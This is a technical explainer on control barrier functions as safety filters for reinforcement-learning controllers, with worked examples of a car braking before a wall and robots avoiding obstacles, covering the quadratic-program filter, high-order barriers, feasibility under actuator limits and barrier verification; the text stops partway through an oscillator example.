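# Control barrier functions as a safety filter for reinforcement learning

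## How a barrier function corrects an action proposed by a learned policy

A control barrier function is a function of a machine's state that determines which actions will keep the machine inside a region it can always stay in. Engineers use these functions to build safety filters, which are software placed between a controller and the actuators (the motors, brakes or valves that carry out its commands). The filter passes safe commands unchanged and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. The method grew out of control theory, and *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) lists adaptive cruise control, walking robots and quadrotors among its uses. More recently, engineers have applied it to controllers learned by trial and error. These controllers can be very capable, but their training doesn't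 guarantee what they will do in states they have rarely met.

### The policy and the machine it controls

A machine's state x is a list of the numbers that affect what happens next, such as positions and velocities. The action u is the command sent to the actuators. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer learns the policy by trial and error. It observes the state, applies an action, and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones weighted less.

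A reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict to learn which ones earn high rewards. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) traces much of the safety problem to this exploration. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz et al., 2019) noted that most successes of RL on physical systems were still confined to simulators, where a crash does no physical damage. Learned policies have since moved onto real hardware, including a humanoid robot that climbed stairs and walked around obstacles in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner et al., 2025).

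A safety filter acts on each command as the policy issues it, regardless of what the policy has learned. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for every violation affects commands only through what the policy learns, and someone has to choose the size of the penalty. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small penalty weight can permit violations, while a large one can make the policy too cautious to do its job.

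To do that, the filter needs a model of how the machine responds. Most work on barriers assumes a control-affine system, one whose state changes as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the drift, the change in state with no command, and g(x) gives the effect of each unit of command. Both can be nonlinear in the state, but the method depends on the action entering linearly.

A car drives straight at a wall. Its state is the gap s to the wall, in metres, and the closing speed v, in metres per second. The action u is its acceleration towards the wall, which the engine and brakes limit to between −4 and +4 m/s². The gap shrinks at speed v, and v changes at rate u, so ds/dt = −v and dv/dt = u. In the general notation, f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, 1).

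### Why "safe now" is not enough

The safety requirement is that the car does not hit the wall. The constraint set contains all states that meet this requirement at the present moment, here those with s ≥ 0. A car one metre from the wall and approaching it at 6 m/s has not crashed, so its state is in the constraint set. But a car that brakes at 4 m/s² from speed v travels v²/(2 × 4) = v²/8 metres before it stops, which is 4.5 metres at 6 m/s. Even with full braking, this car would hit the wall at about 5.3 m/s. Only a car moving slower than about 2.8 m/s at that distance can still stop in time.

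So the filter has to keep the system in a smaller set, one that is control-invariant. From every state in a control-invariant set, some sequence of allowed actions keeps the system in the set forever. For the approaching car, the states with s ≥ v²/8 form such a set, because full braking keeps the car in it until the car stops. It is the largest such set, since the car hits the wall from any state outside it. More complicated machines can also be safe at one moment but unable to stay safe. Zhang and colleagues work with a humanoid that has 29 degrees of freedom and must keep clear of a person, and a strong push can make a violation unavoidable while the robot is still touching nothing.

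The names for these sets vary from paper to paper. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a widely used overview, calls the larger one the "allowable set" and the smaller one the "safe set". *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) calls the larger one the "safe set" and the smaller one the "largest feasible set". The sign convention for h also varies. Most of the control literature treats positive values as safe, but Zhang and colleagues use h for harm, so positive values are violations.

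### The barrier condition

A barrier h turns the set into a number. It is a smooth function of the state, with h > 0 inside the set that the filter will protect, h = 0 on the boundary and h < 0 outside. The states with h ≥ 0 are the certified set. For the car,

h = s − v²/8 for v ≥ 0

and the value has a plain meaning: it is the length of gap that would remain after an emergency stop. (When the car is backing away from the wall, v is negative and h is simply s.) At s = 10 m and v = 6 m/s the car needs 4.5 m to stop, so h = 5.5 m.

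The filter works by controlling how fast h changes. By the chain rule, the rate of change of h along the machine's motion is the gradient of h multiplied by dx/dt, and because the system is control-affine this splits into two parts:

dh/dt = L_f h + L_g h·u

L_f h and L_g h are Lie derivatives, which are rates of change of a function along a given flow. L_f h is the rate at which h would change from drift alone, and L_g h is the change in that rate for each unit of action. For the car, the gradient of h is (1, −v/4), so L_f h = −v and L_g h = −v/4. At 6 m/s, these are −6 and −1.5, so the margin shrinks by 6 metres per second when the car coasts, and by another 1.5 metres per second for each m/s² of acceleration.

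The barrier condition sets a floor under this rate:

L_f h + L_g h·u + α(h) ≥ 0

The barrier condition requires dh/dt ≥ −α(h). The designer chooses the rate function α, which must be zero at h = 0 and increase with h. The simplest choice is a constant multiple of h. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the certified set, where α(h) is large, but only slowly near the boundary, where α(h) is small, and not at all on the boundary itself.

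With α(h) = h, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −h. If h fell at exactly the rate −h, it would follow the curve h(0)e^(−t), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Since h falls no faster than that, it stays on or above the curve, and the system stays safe. The comparison lemma of differential-equation theory extends this argument to other choices of α. Yang and colleagues use a discrete-time version, in which h must keep at least a fraction ρ of its value at each step, so at least ρ^k of the original margin remains after k steps. With ρ = 0.9, ten steps can use up about 65 per cent of the margin, but no number of steps can use up all of it.

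The main contribution of α is to let h decrease while the margin is large. A stricter rule, that h must never decrease, would also be safe, but Guerrier and colleagues call it too restrictive because it lets the state change only in ways that preserve or widen the margin. On the car, dh/dt = −v − (v/4)u, which is non-negative at positive speed only when u ≤ −4. The stricter rule would therefore make the car brake at full force from the moment it began to roll, even with the wall a kilometre away.

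Ames and colleagues show that the converse also holds if the certified set is closed and bounded and the gradient of h does not vanish on its boundary. In that case, if some controller can keep the system inside the set, h satisfies the barrier condition there for a suitable α. The barrier condition therefore does not exclude any such set that a controller can keep safe.

The condition can also return the system to the certified set after a disturbance pushes it out. Outside the set, α(h) is negative, so the condition requires h to rise. This works only where some allowed action can make h rise fast enough. In the car example, no action can raise h once it is negative and the car is still closing on the wall. Even full braking only holds h constant, so the car cannot recover the stopping distance it has lost.

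The theorem also requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary and that the controller be Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output changes at most in proportion to the change in the state. If either requirement fails, the system can pass the boundary test and still leave the set. Suppose h = x³ and the system moves steadily left, with dx/dt = −1. At the boundary x = 0, the rate dh/dt = −3x² is zero, so the test passes, but the system leaves the set. The Lipschitz requirement fails when h = x and dx/dt = −2√|x|. The rate at x = 0 is again zero. One solution from that point stays there, but another leaves along x = −t². According to Ames and colleagues, the 2017 paper that established the method did not state the gradient requirement explicitly, although its proof depends on it.

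### From Nagumo's theorem to the modern filter

The core of this argument dates from May 1942, when Mitio Nagumo, a mathematician at Osaka, presented it in a short paper in German. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) gives the paper in English. Nagumo asked when every solution of a differential equation that starts in a given set remains there. One of the paper's theorems describes the set by a function that is negative or zero inside it, and shows that solutions cannot escape if the function is strictly decreasing wherever it equals zero. If h is the negative of that function, the condition becomes dh/dt > 0 wherever h = 0. Another theorem requires only that some solution from each point of the set stays inside for a while, but adds a Lipschitz-type condition on the equation. In the form that control engineers now quote, for a smooth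 h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the set h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point.

Bony and Brezis, among others, rediscovered the result around 1970. In the 2000s it reappeared as the barrier certificate, a function used to prove that a finished system is safe. The function must be at most zero on all the starting states, positive on all the unsafe ones, and never increasing as the system runs. Finding such a function proves that the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one. The word "barrier" came from optimisation, where a barrier function is a term added to the objective to keep a search away from forbidden regions.

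A certificate checks a system whose behaviour is already fixed, but a filter has to choose actions. Viability theory, a separate branch of mathematics, had meanwhile moved from invariant sets to control-invariant ones and had considered the special case dh/dt ≥ −h. The first definition to use the name "control barrier function" required an action that keeps h from falling at all, which is stricter than necessary. The 2014 conference paper *Control barrier function based quadratic programs with application to adaptive cruise control* introduced the modern version, using a barrier that grows to infinity at the edge of the set. This barrier is undefined outside the set, so it is hard to use once noise has pushed a real machine out of the set.

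*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2017) is the journal paper that most later work cites. It set out the barrier condition in the form given above, with an h that is zero at the boundary and remains defined beyond it. It also combined the barrier with a performance objective in one small optimisation problem, which the controller solves as it runs. That objective was a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from a target that the controller is designed to reduce to zero. When safety and performance conflict, the program relaxes the performance requirement but not the safety condition. A learned policy can replace the performance objective without requiring a change to the safety constraint.

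### The quadratic program and its solution

Call the policy's proposal u_p. The filter looks for the action nearest to it among those that meet the barrier condition:

minimise ½‖u − u_p‖² over all u

subject to L_f h + L_g h·u + α(h) ≥ 0

A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and this one is called the CBF-QP. The constraint is linear in u because the system is control-affine and the terms L_f h, L_g h and α(h) depend only on the state, which is known when the action is chosen. However complicated the physics, the constraint is a flat boundary in the space of actions, with permitted actions on one side and forbidden ones on the other. Guerrier and colleagues say this is why the field favors control-affine models, since there are many fast numerical methods for quadratic programs.

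With a single constraint and no input limits, nobody needs a numerical method. Insert the proposal into the condition and call the result r:

r = L_f h + L_g h·u_p + α(h)

If r ≥ 0, the proposal already satisfies the constraint. Its distance from itself is zero, and no other action can beat that, so the filter passes it through. If r < 0, the proposal lies on the forbidden side. The nearest permitted point is then on the boundary itself, and the shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, along the direction of L_g h. The answer must therefore have the form u = u_p + λ(L_g h)ᵀ for some number λ, where the ᵀ turns the row of numbers L_g h into a column. Putting this into the condition and setting the left side to zero gives r + λ‖L_g h‖² = 0, so λ = −r/‖L_g h‖². Both cases fit into one formula:

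u = u_p + [max(0, −r) / ‖L_g h‖²] (L_g h)ᵀ

Mestres and colleagues derive the general result from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Their result covers any number of barriers at once and weights the distance, so a designer can make a change in steering count for more than a change in braking. The formula breaks down only where L_g h = 0. No action immediately affects h at such a state, so the condition holds either for every action or for none. A valid barrier is one for which it holds.

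For the car at s = 10 m and v = 6 m/s, with α(h) = h, the condition is −6 − 1.5u + 5.5 ≥ 0, which means u ≤ −0.33. If the policy proposes +2 m/s², then r = −6 − 3 + 5.5 = −3.5, and the correction is (3.5/2.25) × (−1.5) = −2.33. The car receives 2 − 2.33 = −0.33 m/s², which is light braking. The proposed action would have made h fall at 9 m/s. The condition allows at most 5.5 m/s, which is the rate the corrected action produces. If the policy had proposed −1 m/s², the filter would have left it unchanged.

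With one actuator, projection amounts to a cap on the action. With two, it can reduce one component of the action and leave the other unchanged. Consider a small robot on a flat floor whose action is its velocity, standing 2 m to the right of the centre of a round pillar with a radius of 1 m. Let h be the distance to the pillar's surface, here 1 m. The drift is zero and L_g h is the unit vector pointing away from the pillar, so with α(h) = h the condition limits the speed of approach to 1 m/s. If the policy proposes to move at 3 m/s towards the pillar and 2 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, because only the motion towards the pillar reduces h.

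Cheng and colleagues were the first to combine barrier controllers of this kind with model-free RL, which learns from experience without a model of the machine. Their executed action is the policy's proposal plus the smallest correction that makes it safe. They tested this method on a balancing pendulum and on a simulated car in a line of traffic. Their program includes a heavily penalised slack term so that it still returns an action when the actuators cannot deliver a safe one.

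The newest filters follow the same pattern, even where a learned estimate has replaced the formula for h. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes most existing filters as comparing a safety margin with a threshold, letting the policy's action through when the margin is above it and otherwise substituting another action or projecting the proposed one. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines projection and substitution. It takes a fixed number of search steps towards the nearest action that is safe according to a learned estimate, and if it finds none, it switches to a fallback policy. The CBF-QP is mathematically the simplest of these schemes because its boundary is flat and the nearest point on it can be computed in closed form.

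### What the rate function trades

The choice of α determines how fast the machine may approach the boundary of the certified set, but does not move that boundary. With α(h) = 2h, the condition for the car at s = 10 m and v = 6 m/s becomes −6 − 1.5u + 11 ≥ 0, or u ≤ 3.33. The filter therefore leaves the proposed +2 unchanged, whereas it cut it to −0.33 under α(h) = h, and an ideal car avoids the wall with either α.

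For α(h) = ah, where a is a positive constant, the car's limit is u ≤ 4(ah/v − 1). A few values show how this limit applies to a policy that keeps proposing +2.

| Rate function | Highest permitted u at s = 10 m, v = 6 m/s | Action after filtering +2 | Gap at which the filter starts to alter +2, at 6 m/s | How fast the limit then falls, in m/s² per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α(h) = 0.5h | −2.17 | −2.17 | 22.5 m | 5 |
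| α(h) = h | −0.33 | −0.33 | 13.5 m | 8 |
| α(h) = 2h | 3.33 | +2 | 9.0 m | 14 |

With a small a, the filter intervenes early and gently. It starts to restrict the car more than twenty metres from the wall, which slows the approach even when a fast one would be useful, as in a parking manoeuvre. As a approaches zero, the acceleration limit tends to −4, which is the overcautious rule that h may never fall. With a large a, the filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged until late. It then has to reduce the acceleration steeply with little margin left, when an error in the measured gap or a slow response from the brakes matters most. As a grows, the filter acts more like an emergency brake that does nothing until the last possible moment and then applies full force.

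Every α with the required properties gives the same theoretical guarantee, so the choice depends on how noisy the sensors are, how abruptly the actuators can move, and how much early interference hurts the task. α can also be nonlinear. A function that is flat near zero and steeper further out allows free movement in the interior and becomes strict close to the edge. In the discrete-time form that Cheng and colleagues use, the corresponding parameter is a number η between 0 and 1, the largest share of the margin that one step may use up.

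### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that h stays at or above zero, but not that the robot completes its task. If the goal is directly behind the pillar and the policy proposes to drive straight there, the proposal has no sideways component for the filter to preserve. The filter reduces the approach speed as the distance shrinks, and the robot gradually stops in front of the pillar, safe but short of its goal. A robot that starts slightly off the line will slide round the pillar, so the trap is narrow in this simple case, but it can be wider in others. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a filter to a controller that works well can create resting points that attract the states around them, as well as endless loops and trajectories that grow without limit. The paper also shows that,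 for linear systems, adjusting the controller and the filter together can remove some of these resting points. Kushwaha and Biron list this sort of deadlock among the open problems of barrier filters in RL.

Choosing the safe action nearest to the proposal has a related weakness. The CBF-QP minimizes only the distance between the executed action and the proposal at the current instant, and a small change now can greatly reduce later reward. Zhang and colleagues call such filters myopic for this reason. A larger correction made early might serve the task better than a long series of minimal ones, but the program has no term for later reward.

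Even the guarantee about h is conditional. The filter computes L_f h and L_g h from a model and a measured state, and an error in either one puts the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in the wrong place. The filter must also return its answer before the machine has moved far from the state used in the computation. Finally, the program must be feasible, meaning that at least one action within the input limits satisfies every constraint. The closed form above ignores those limits and can return a command that the actuators cannot carry out.

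The barrier must also be valid, meaning that at every certified state some allowed action meets the barrier condition. This has to be checked separately, because the formula still produces corrections from an invalid barrier, with no sign that anything is wrong. The car's barrier is valid. Full braking (u = −4) gives dh/dt = −v + v = 0 at any closing speed, and h does not fall when the car is at rest or backing away. Braking fully on the approach therefore satisfies the condition throughout the certified set for every choice of α.

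## Choosing a barrier that the actuators can enforce

The car's barrier, h = s − v²/8, came from a braking calculation and subtracts the braking distance from s, the gap to the wall. Using the safety requirement itself as the barrier, h = s, would avoid the calculation but leave out the braking distance.

### When the action is missing from the condition

The rate of change of s is −v, which does not depend on the action, so L_g h is zero everywhere and the barrier condition reduces to −v + α(s) ≥ 0. The filter cannot affect whether this condition holds by changing the action. With α(s) = s, every action satisfies it at 10 m and 6 m/s, including full acceleration. At 5 m and 6 m/s no action does, although the car could still stop with half a metre to spare. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, find the same zero coefficient for a cruise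 controller that must keep its distance from the car in front.

The engine and brakes change the speed v, and affect the gap s only through it. The relative degree of a function is the number of times one has to differentiate it with respect to time before the action u appears. Differentiating s once gives −v and twice gives −u, so s has relative degree two. The barrier s − v²/8 already contains v, so its relative degree is one while the car is moving. For the robot beside the pillar, the distance also had relative degree one, because the robot's action was its velocity.

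Slow actuators raise the relative degree of safety constraints. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) models an aircraft whose ailerons and rudder lag behind their commands. The aircraft's limits on roll rate and sideslip have relative degree three.

### High-order barriers

Nguyen and Sreenath proposed a way round the missing action in 2016, the exponential control barrier function. Xiao and Belta generalised it to the high-order barrier. Both methods build a chain of functions, each from the one before, until the action appears. For the car, with positive constants k₁ and k₂ as gains, the chain is

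ψ₀ = s

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + k₁ψ₀ = k₁s − v

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + k₂ψ₁ = −u − k₁v + k₂(k₁s − v)

The filter enforces ψ₂ ≥ 0. This is the ordinary barrier condition for ψ₁, so ψ₁ stays at or above zero if it starts there. Since ψ₁ ≥ 0 is the barrier condition for s, the gap likewise stays at or above zero. The CBF-QP keeps its form because ψ₂ is linear in u. A constraint of relative degree three needs one more function, ψ₃, defined in the same way.

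The exponential barrier takes its name from its constant gains. If the car always drives at the edge of the condition, with ψ₂ = 0 and unequal gains, the gap follows a mixture of e^(−k₁t) and e^(−k₂t). Xiao and Belta allow each gain to be replaced by any increasing function that is zero at zero. In their cruise-control simulations, a square-root version restricted the car from the start, 90 metres before it reached the minimum distance, and kept it from reaching its desired speed. A quadratic version restricted the car later but then needed harder braking.

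The argument works only if ψ₀ and ψ₁ are both non-negative at the start. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) stresses that the controller keeps the system inside the intersection of the sets where ψ₀ ≥ 0 and ψ₁ ≥ 0, which is smaller than the original constraint set. With k₁ = 1, the car's certified set contains only states with v ≤ s. A car 2 m from the wall at 3 m/s lies outside it, even though it needs only 1.1 m to stop.

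### A condition that the brakes cannot meet

This construction does not account for the input limits. With both gains equal to 1, the condition ψ₂ ≥ 0 becomes u ≤ −2v + s. At s = 6 m and v = 6 m/s, ψ₁ = 0, so the car is on the edge of the certified set, and the condition requires u ≤ −6. The brakes can deliver only −4, so the CBF-QP is infeasible, even though the car can stop in 4.5 m with 1.5 m left over.

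Changing k₂ makes no difference at this state, because it multiplies k₁s − v, which is zero on the edge. The constraint reduces to u ≤ −k₁v, so the braking needed there grows with speed, and with k₁ = 1 it exceeds the limit above 4 m/s. Breeden and Panagou (2021) observe in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* that exponential barriers and several related constructions are provably feasible only when the actions are unbounded. High-order barriers can respect the limits if their functions are chosen suitably, but finding such functions may not be straightforward.

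Their own construction starts from the limits. Suppose that, at every state in the constraint set, some allowed action can slow the closing of the gap at a constant rate a_max. The barrier is then the constraint function minus the amount it will still fall during such braking:

h = s − (ds/dt)²/(2a_max) when ds/dt < 0, and h = s otherwise

With a_max = 4, this is s − v²/8. Breeden and Panagou write it with the opposite sign. Like the car's barrier, it is valid because braking at a_max holds h constant.

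On the boundary of this set the condition requires exactly −4. The table compares the two barriers at several states.

| Gap and speed | Stopping distance | High-order barrier, both gains 1 | Stopping-distance barrier, α(h) = h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, 6 m/s | 4.5 m | u ≤ −2.00 | u ≤ −0.33 |
| 6 m, 6 m/s | 4.5 m | u ≤ −6.00, infeasible | u ≤ −3.00 |
| 4.5 m, 6 m/s | 4.5 m | outside the certified set | u ≤ −4.00 |
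| 2 m, 3 m/s | 1.1 m | outside the certified set | u ≤ −2.83 |
| 10 m, 10 m/s | 12.5 m | u ≤ −10.00, infeasible | outside the certified set |

The high-order barrier excludes slow cars that could easily stop, but it includes a car 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, which will hit it whatever the controller does.

Policies do not reliably learn the stopping boundary from training alone. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) tested three constrained RL algorithms (PPO-Lag, P3O and CUP) on an emergency-braking task, and each violated the stopping condition from at least one starting state.

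### How much braking to count on

The stopping-distance barrier works only if the car can brake at a_max everywhere in the constraint set, so a_max must be set for the worst operating conditions and used in all others. *Optimal control barrier functions for RL based safe powertrain control* (2024) calculates maximum deceleration for a fully loaded vehicle driving downhill. If such conditions reduced the example car's maximum deceleration to 3 m/s², its barrier would have to be s − v²/6, and it would need 6 m to stop from 6 m/s instead of 4.5 m. A delay in brake response would increase this distance further.

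*Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) shows that a minimum-braking-distance constraint from earlier work on cruise control, meant to account for the braking limit, can still conflict with that limit and make the program infeasible. A braking-distance formula therefore needs to be checked against the vehicle model and limits that the filter will use.

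*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) measures how hard it is to keep a system inside a set. Its "invariance authority demand" is the largest share of the available actuation that the system needs anywhere on the boundary to avoid leaving. If the brakes can deliver 4 m/s², the set s ≥ v²/8 has a demand of 1, because staying inside takes full braking at the boundary. The set s ≥ v²/6 has a demand of 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the braking in reserve. For the raw constraint s ≥ 0, the demand is infinite, because no brakes, however strong, can keep a car from hitting the wall once it touches it at positive speed.

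### Several barriers at once

Most machines have more than one limit, and each adds a constraint to the CBF-QP. Even if each barrier is valid by itself, there may be no action that satisfies all the constraints. Suppose a robot in a corridor has velocity u as its action and a top speed of 2 m/s. Two people walk towards it at 1 m/s, one from the left and one from the right, and the barriers are its gaps to them, l and r. With α(h) = h and rightward velocity positive, the constraints are u ≥ 1 − l and u ≤ r − 1. The robot is fast enough to get away from either person alone, but when both are half a metre away, it needs u ≥ 0.5 and u ≤ −0.5, which no velocity satisfies.

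*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) defines constraints as compatible at a state if some action satisfies all of them there. It proves compatibility for fixed upper and lower limits on a machine's outputs, such as its position and tilt. The proof requires as many outputs as the action has components, and the action must be able to push each output independently of the others. Each pair of limits then leaves an interval of permitted actions whose width is proportional to the distance between the limits, so it is never empty. The result is quite general because it covers nonlinear systems, but it assumes unlimited actuators. Real actuators may be unable to deliver any action in the interval.

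Spiller, Isbono and Schitz (2025), in *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints*, include input limits and disturbances, for a much narrower class of systems. They consider one position with an upper and a lower bound, controlled through its acceleration. Each bound gets a stopping-distance barrier, with a_max set to the braking that remains under the worst disturbance. The difficulty is that one barrier has to allow for a gust pushing the system up and the other for a gust pushing it down, and the two allowances can use up all the permitted actions. Spiller and colleagues prove that a common action within the limits always exists if both barriers have the same gain and that gain is at least

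2w_max √(2/(L·a_max))

where w_max is the largest disturbance and L is the distance between the bounds. For the example car between two walls 20 m apart, disturbances of up to 1 m/s² leave a_max = 3, and the gain has to be at least 0.37. In the paper's own example, an aircraft changes height within a 20 m band and has barely more control than the disturbance takes away. It needs a gain of about 8.7.

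For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues can check feasibility across a whole region of states before deployment. They assume that the constraint functions are linear and that the set of allowed actions has flat faces. Each barrier then puts an upper or lower bound on a fixed combination of the actions. Barriers that restrict the same combination are compatible if the highest lower bound does not exceed the lowest upper bound. If the actuator limits on the separate combinations are also independent, a linear program can check this condition for every state in the region.

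Their worked example is a system like the car, with five constraints and actions between −2 and 2. In the original design, the certified set includes a state where one barrier alone requires an action of at least 2.6. The repair halves the inner gains (k₁ in the car's chain) of the two position limits, which removes such states from the certified set. The program is then feasible throughout the set if all five constraints share a final gain (k₂) of at least 7/19.

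The same approach also kept roll rate, sideslip and sideways load within their limits in a nonlinear aircraft simulation. A filter that handled only roll rate and sideslip let the load reach 0.00975 g, above the limit of 0.008 g. The proof covers only the linear model.

Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, drop the linearity assumption and allow any number of robots with convex input limits, but their test checks feasibility only at a single instant. The test considers every weighted average of the constraints, and the program is feasible exactly when the actuators can supply what each average requires.

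For the car at 6 m and 6 m/s, the high-order barrier requires braking of 6 and the brakes can supply only 4, so brakes 50% stronger would make the constraint feasible. For the robot between the two people, weighting the two constraints equally cancels the action and leaves −0.5 ≥ 0, which is false however powerful the motors are.

### What the usual repairs preserve

Kushwaha and Biron list the feasibility of hard CBF-QP filters among the open problems for safe RL. Engineers who cannot prove feasibility in advance often add a slack variable δ ≥ 0, which relaxes the condition to

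L_f h + L_g h·u + α(h) ≥ −δ

and they add a penalty such as pδ² to the objective. Some δ is always large enough, so the program always returns an action. Cheng and colleagues' filter has a term of this kind. The theorem, however, now gives only dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − δ, and on the boundary any positive δ lets the system leave the certified set. Zinage and Bakolas (2025), in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, warn that the relaxed program no longer guarantees safe actions. Spiller and colleagues make the same point about ranking several barriers by the weights on their slack variables.

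A squared penalty also allows some slack even when none is needed. At 10 m and 6 m/s, the stopping-distance barrier caps the car's action at −0.33, while the policy's action is +2. If the relaxed constraint is u ≤ −0.33 + δ and p = 10, the optimum is δ = 2.33/21 = 0.11, so the car brakes slightly less than the barrier condition requires, even though the brakes are strong enough to meet it. A penalty proportional to δ itself, with a large enough weight, keeps δ at zero whenever a safe action exists, so it is the better choice for a safety constraint. When no safe action exists, the weights still determine which limit the machine breaks and by how much.

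Merging the barriers avoids conflicts between constraints by leaving only one. The merged function has to be positive only where all the original barriers are. Their plain minimum has a kink wherever two of them are equal, so a common substitute is a smooth function that lies slightly below it:

h = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βh₁) + e^(−βh₂))

With β = 5 and two equal gaps, h is about 0.14 m less than either gap, which shrinks the certified set. A larger β shrinks it less but makes the gradient change more abruptly.

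If the merged barrier is valid, the full guarantee holds on the smaller set. Merging does not ensure validity, which needs a separate proof. For example, when the robot is between the two people, a step in either direction closes one gap as fast as it opens the other. When the gaps are equal, L_g h is therefore zero, and h falls at 1 m/s whatever the robot does. Zinage and Bakolas also build the input limits into the merged function, and prove that the program is feasible if such a function exists.

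The remaining repair is to tune the gains. If the car's high-order barrier uses k₁ = k₂ = k, the hardest braking it can require is k times the speed. The barrier is therefore feasible throughout its certified set if k times the car's top speed is at most 4 m/s². For a top speed of 6 m/s, this gives k = 2/3. The guarantee then holds in full, but the car needs a gap of 9 m at 6 m/s, twice its stopping distance, and 4.5 m at 3 m/s, four times its stopping distance. With the stopping-distance barrier, changing the gain does not change the boundary of the certified set.

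Xiao and Belta recommend smaller gains for this purpose. In their simulations, a 1,650 kg car with braking limited to 0.4 g stayed within that limit when the multiplier was 1 for the linear functions or 0.02 for the quadratic ones. Those runs all started from the same state, so they do not establish feasibility across the certified set.

Lowering the gain can also make the constraint infeasible. Spiller and colleagues' condition sets a minimum gain, and Mousavi and colleagues show that raising the final gain can only relax the constraint inside the certified set. Lin and colleagues give a one-dimensional system in which the constraint is feasible everywhere at a certain gain but not at half that gain. Between the centre and the edge of the set, the system drifts outwards faster than the smaller gain permits, even with the actuator at its limit.

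Lin and colleagues call infeasibility representational when the set is control-invariant and only the choice of h or α is at fault. Infeasibility is intrinsic when the set contains states from which the system cannot stay inside, and then no gain can help. In one of their examples, a vehicle approaches the edge of its workspace with a high-order barrier, and the filter doubles the gain from 4 to 8 when the program becomes infeasible. Feasibility returns briefly, but the vehicle still leaves the workspace. They advise checking the set before changing the gains, though for a complicated system that check can be as hard as proving a barrier valid.

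### How infeasibility shows in the logs

A solver reports an infeasible program with a single status flag. Sah and Keshavan point out that the flag does not show which constraints conflict, or whether the cause is weak actuators or a badly chosen barrier. It may also be unclear whether the program was infeasible. General-purpose solvers stop on numerical criteria, and *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that this makes a numerical failure hard to tell from a real conflict.

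With one barrier and separate limits on each actuator, we can check whether any allowed action satisfies the barrier condition in a given state by setting each actuator to the limit that raises h fastest. If the condition fails there, it fails for every allowed action. For the car at 6 m and 6 m/s under the high-order barrier, full braking gives 4 − 12 + 6 = −2, so no allowed action satisfies the condition.

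Some filters do not report when the barrier condition is violated. If the closed-form solution returns −6 and the actuator interface clips it to −4, the log shows no error. An optimization program with slack reports success at every step, even when it has relaxed the condition. To catch these cases, engineers have to log any slack and the value of the barrier condition at the action the machine applied. The theorem does not cover steps where that value is negative.

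An infeasible step need not end in a collision. The example car still stops in time if it brakes fully from 6 m. Lin and colleagues show a system that stays inside its set while the program is infeasible, and they note that a program can also be feasible at states outside the set. A test report therefore needs to count infeasible steps and safety violations separately.

Sah and Keshavan compared ways of dividing responsibility for avoiding collisions among several robots in 320 paired simulations. Choosing the division that maximised the smallest feasibility margin cut the share of infeasible steps from roughly 50 per cent to 6.2 per cent, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160. In 94 per cent of the 52 infeasibility events they examined, their test identified an interaction between robots that, when relaxed, made the program feasible again.

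## Computing and proving a barrier for a nonlinear system

Engineers can check whether any allowed action meets the barrier condition in a given state by setting each actuator to the limit that raises h fastest. A valid barrier must pass this test in all of the infinitely many states in the certified set. For the car, one line of algebra covered them all. Most nonlinear machines have no such formula, so engineers use a computer to find a candidate barrier and prove that it is valid.

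### Checking a candidate and searching for one

Verification proves that a given h is valid, while synthesis searches for a valid h. *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) writes both tasks as nested optimisation problems. In verification, the inner problem finds the allowed action that makes dh/dt largest at each state on the boundary of the certified set, and the outer problem finds the boundary state where this largest rate is lowest. If that lowest value is zero or more, the system can stay in the set. Synthesis adds another outer search, over functions, for the h that makes this lowest value as high as possible.

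Their test system is an oscillator with two state variables and an action between −5 and 5:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = ½(1 − x₂²)x₂ − x₁ + x₁u

The candidates are discs around the origin, h = θ − x₁² − x₂², where θ is the squared radius. By the chain rule,

dh/dt = −x₂²(1 − x₂²) − 2x₁x₂u

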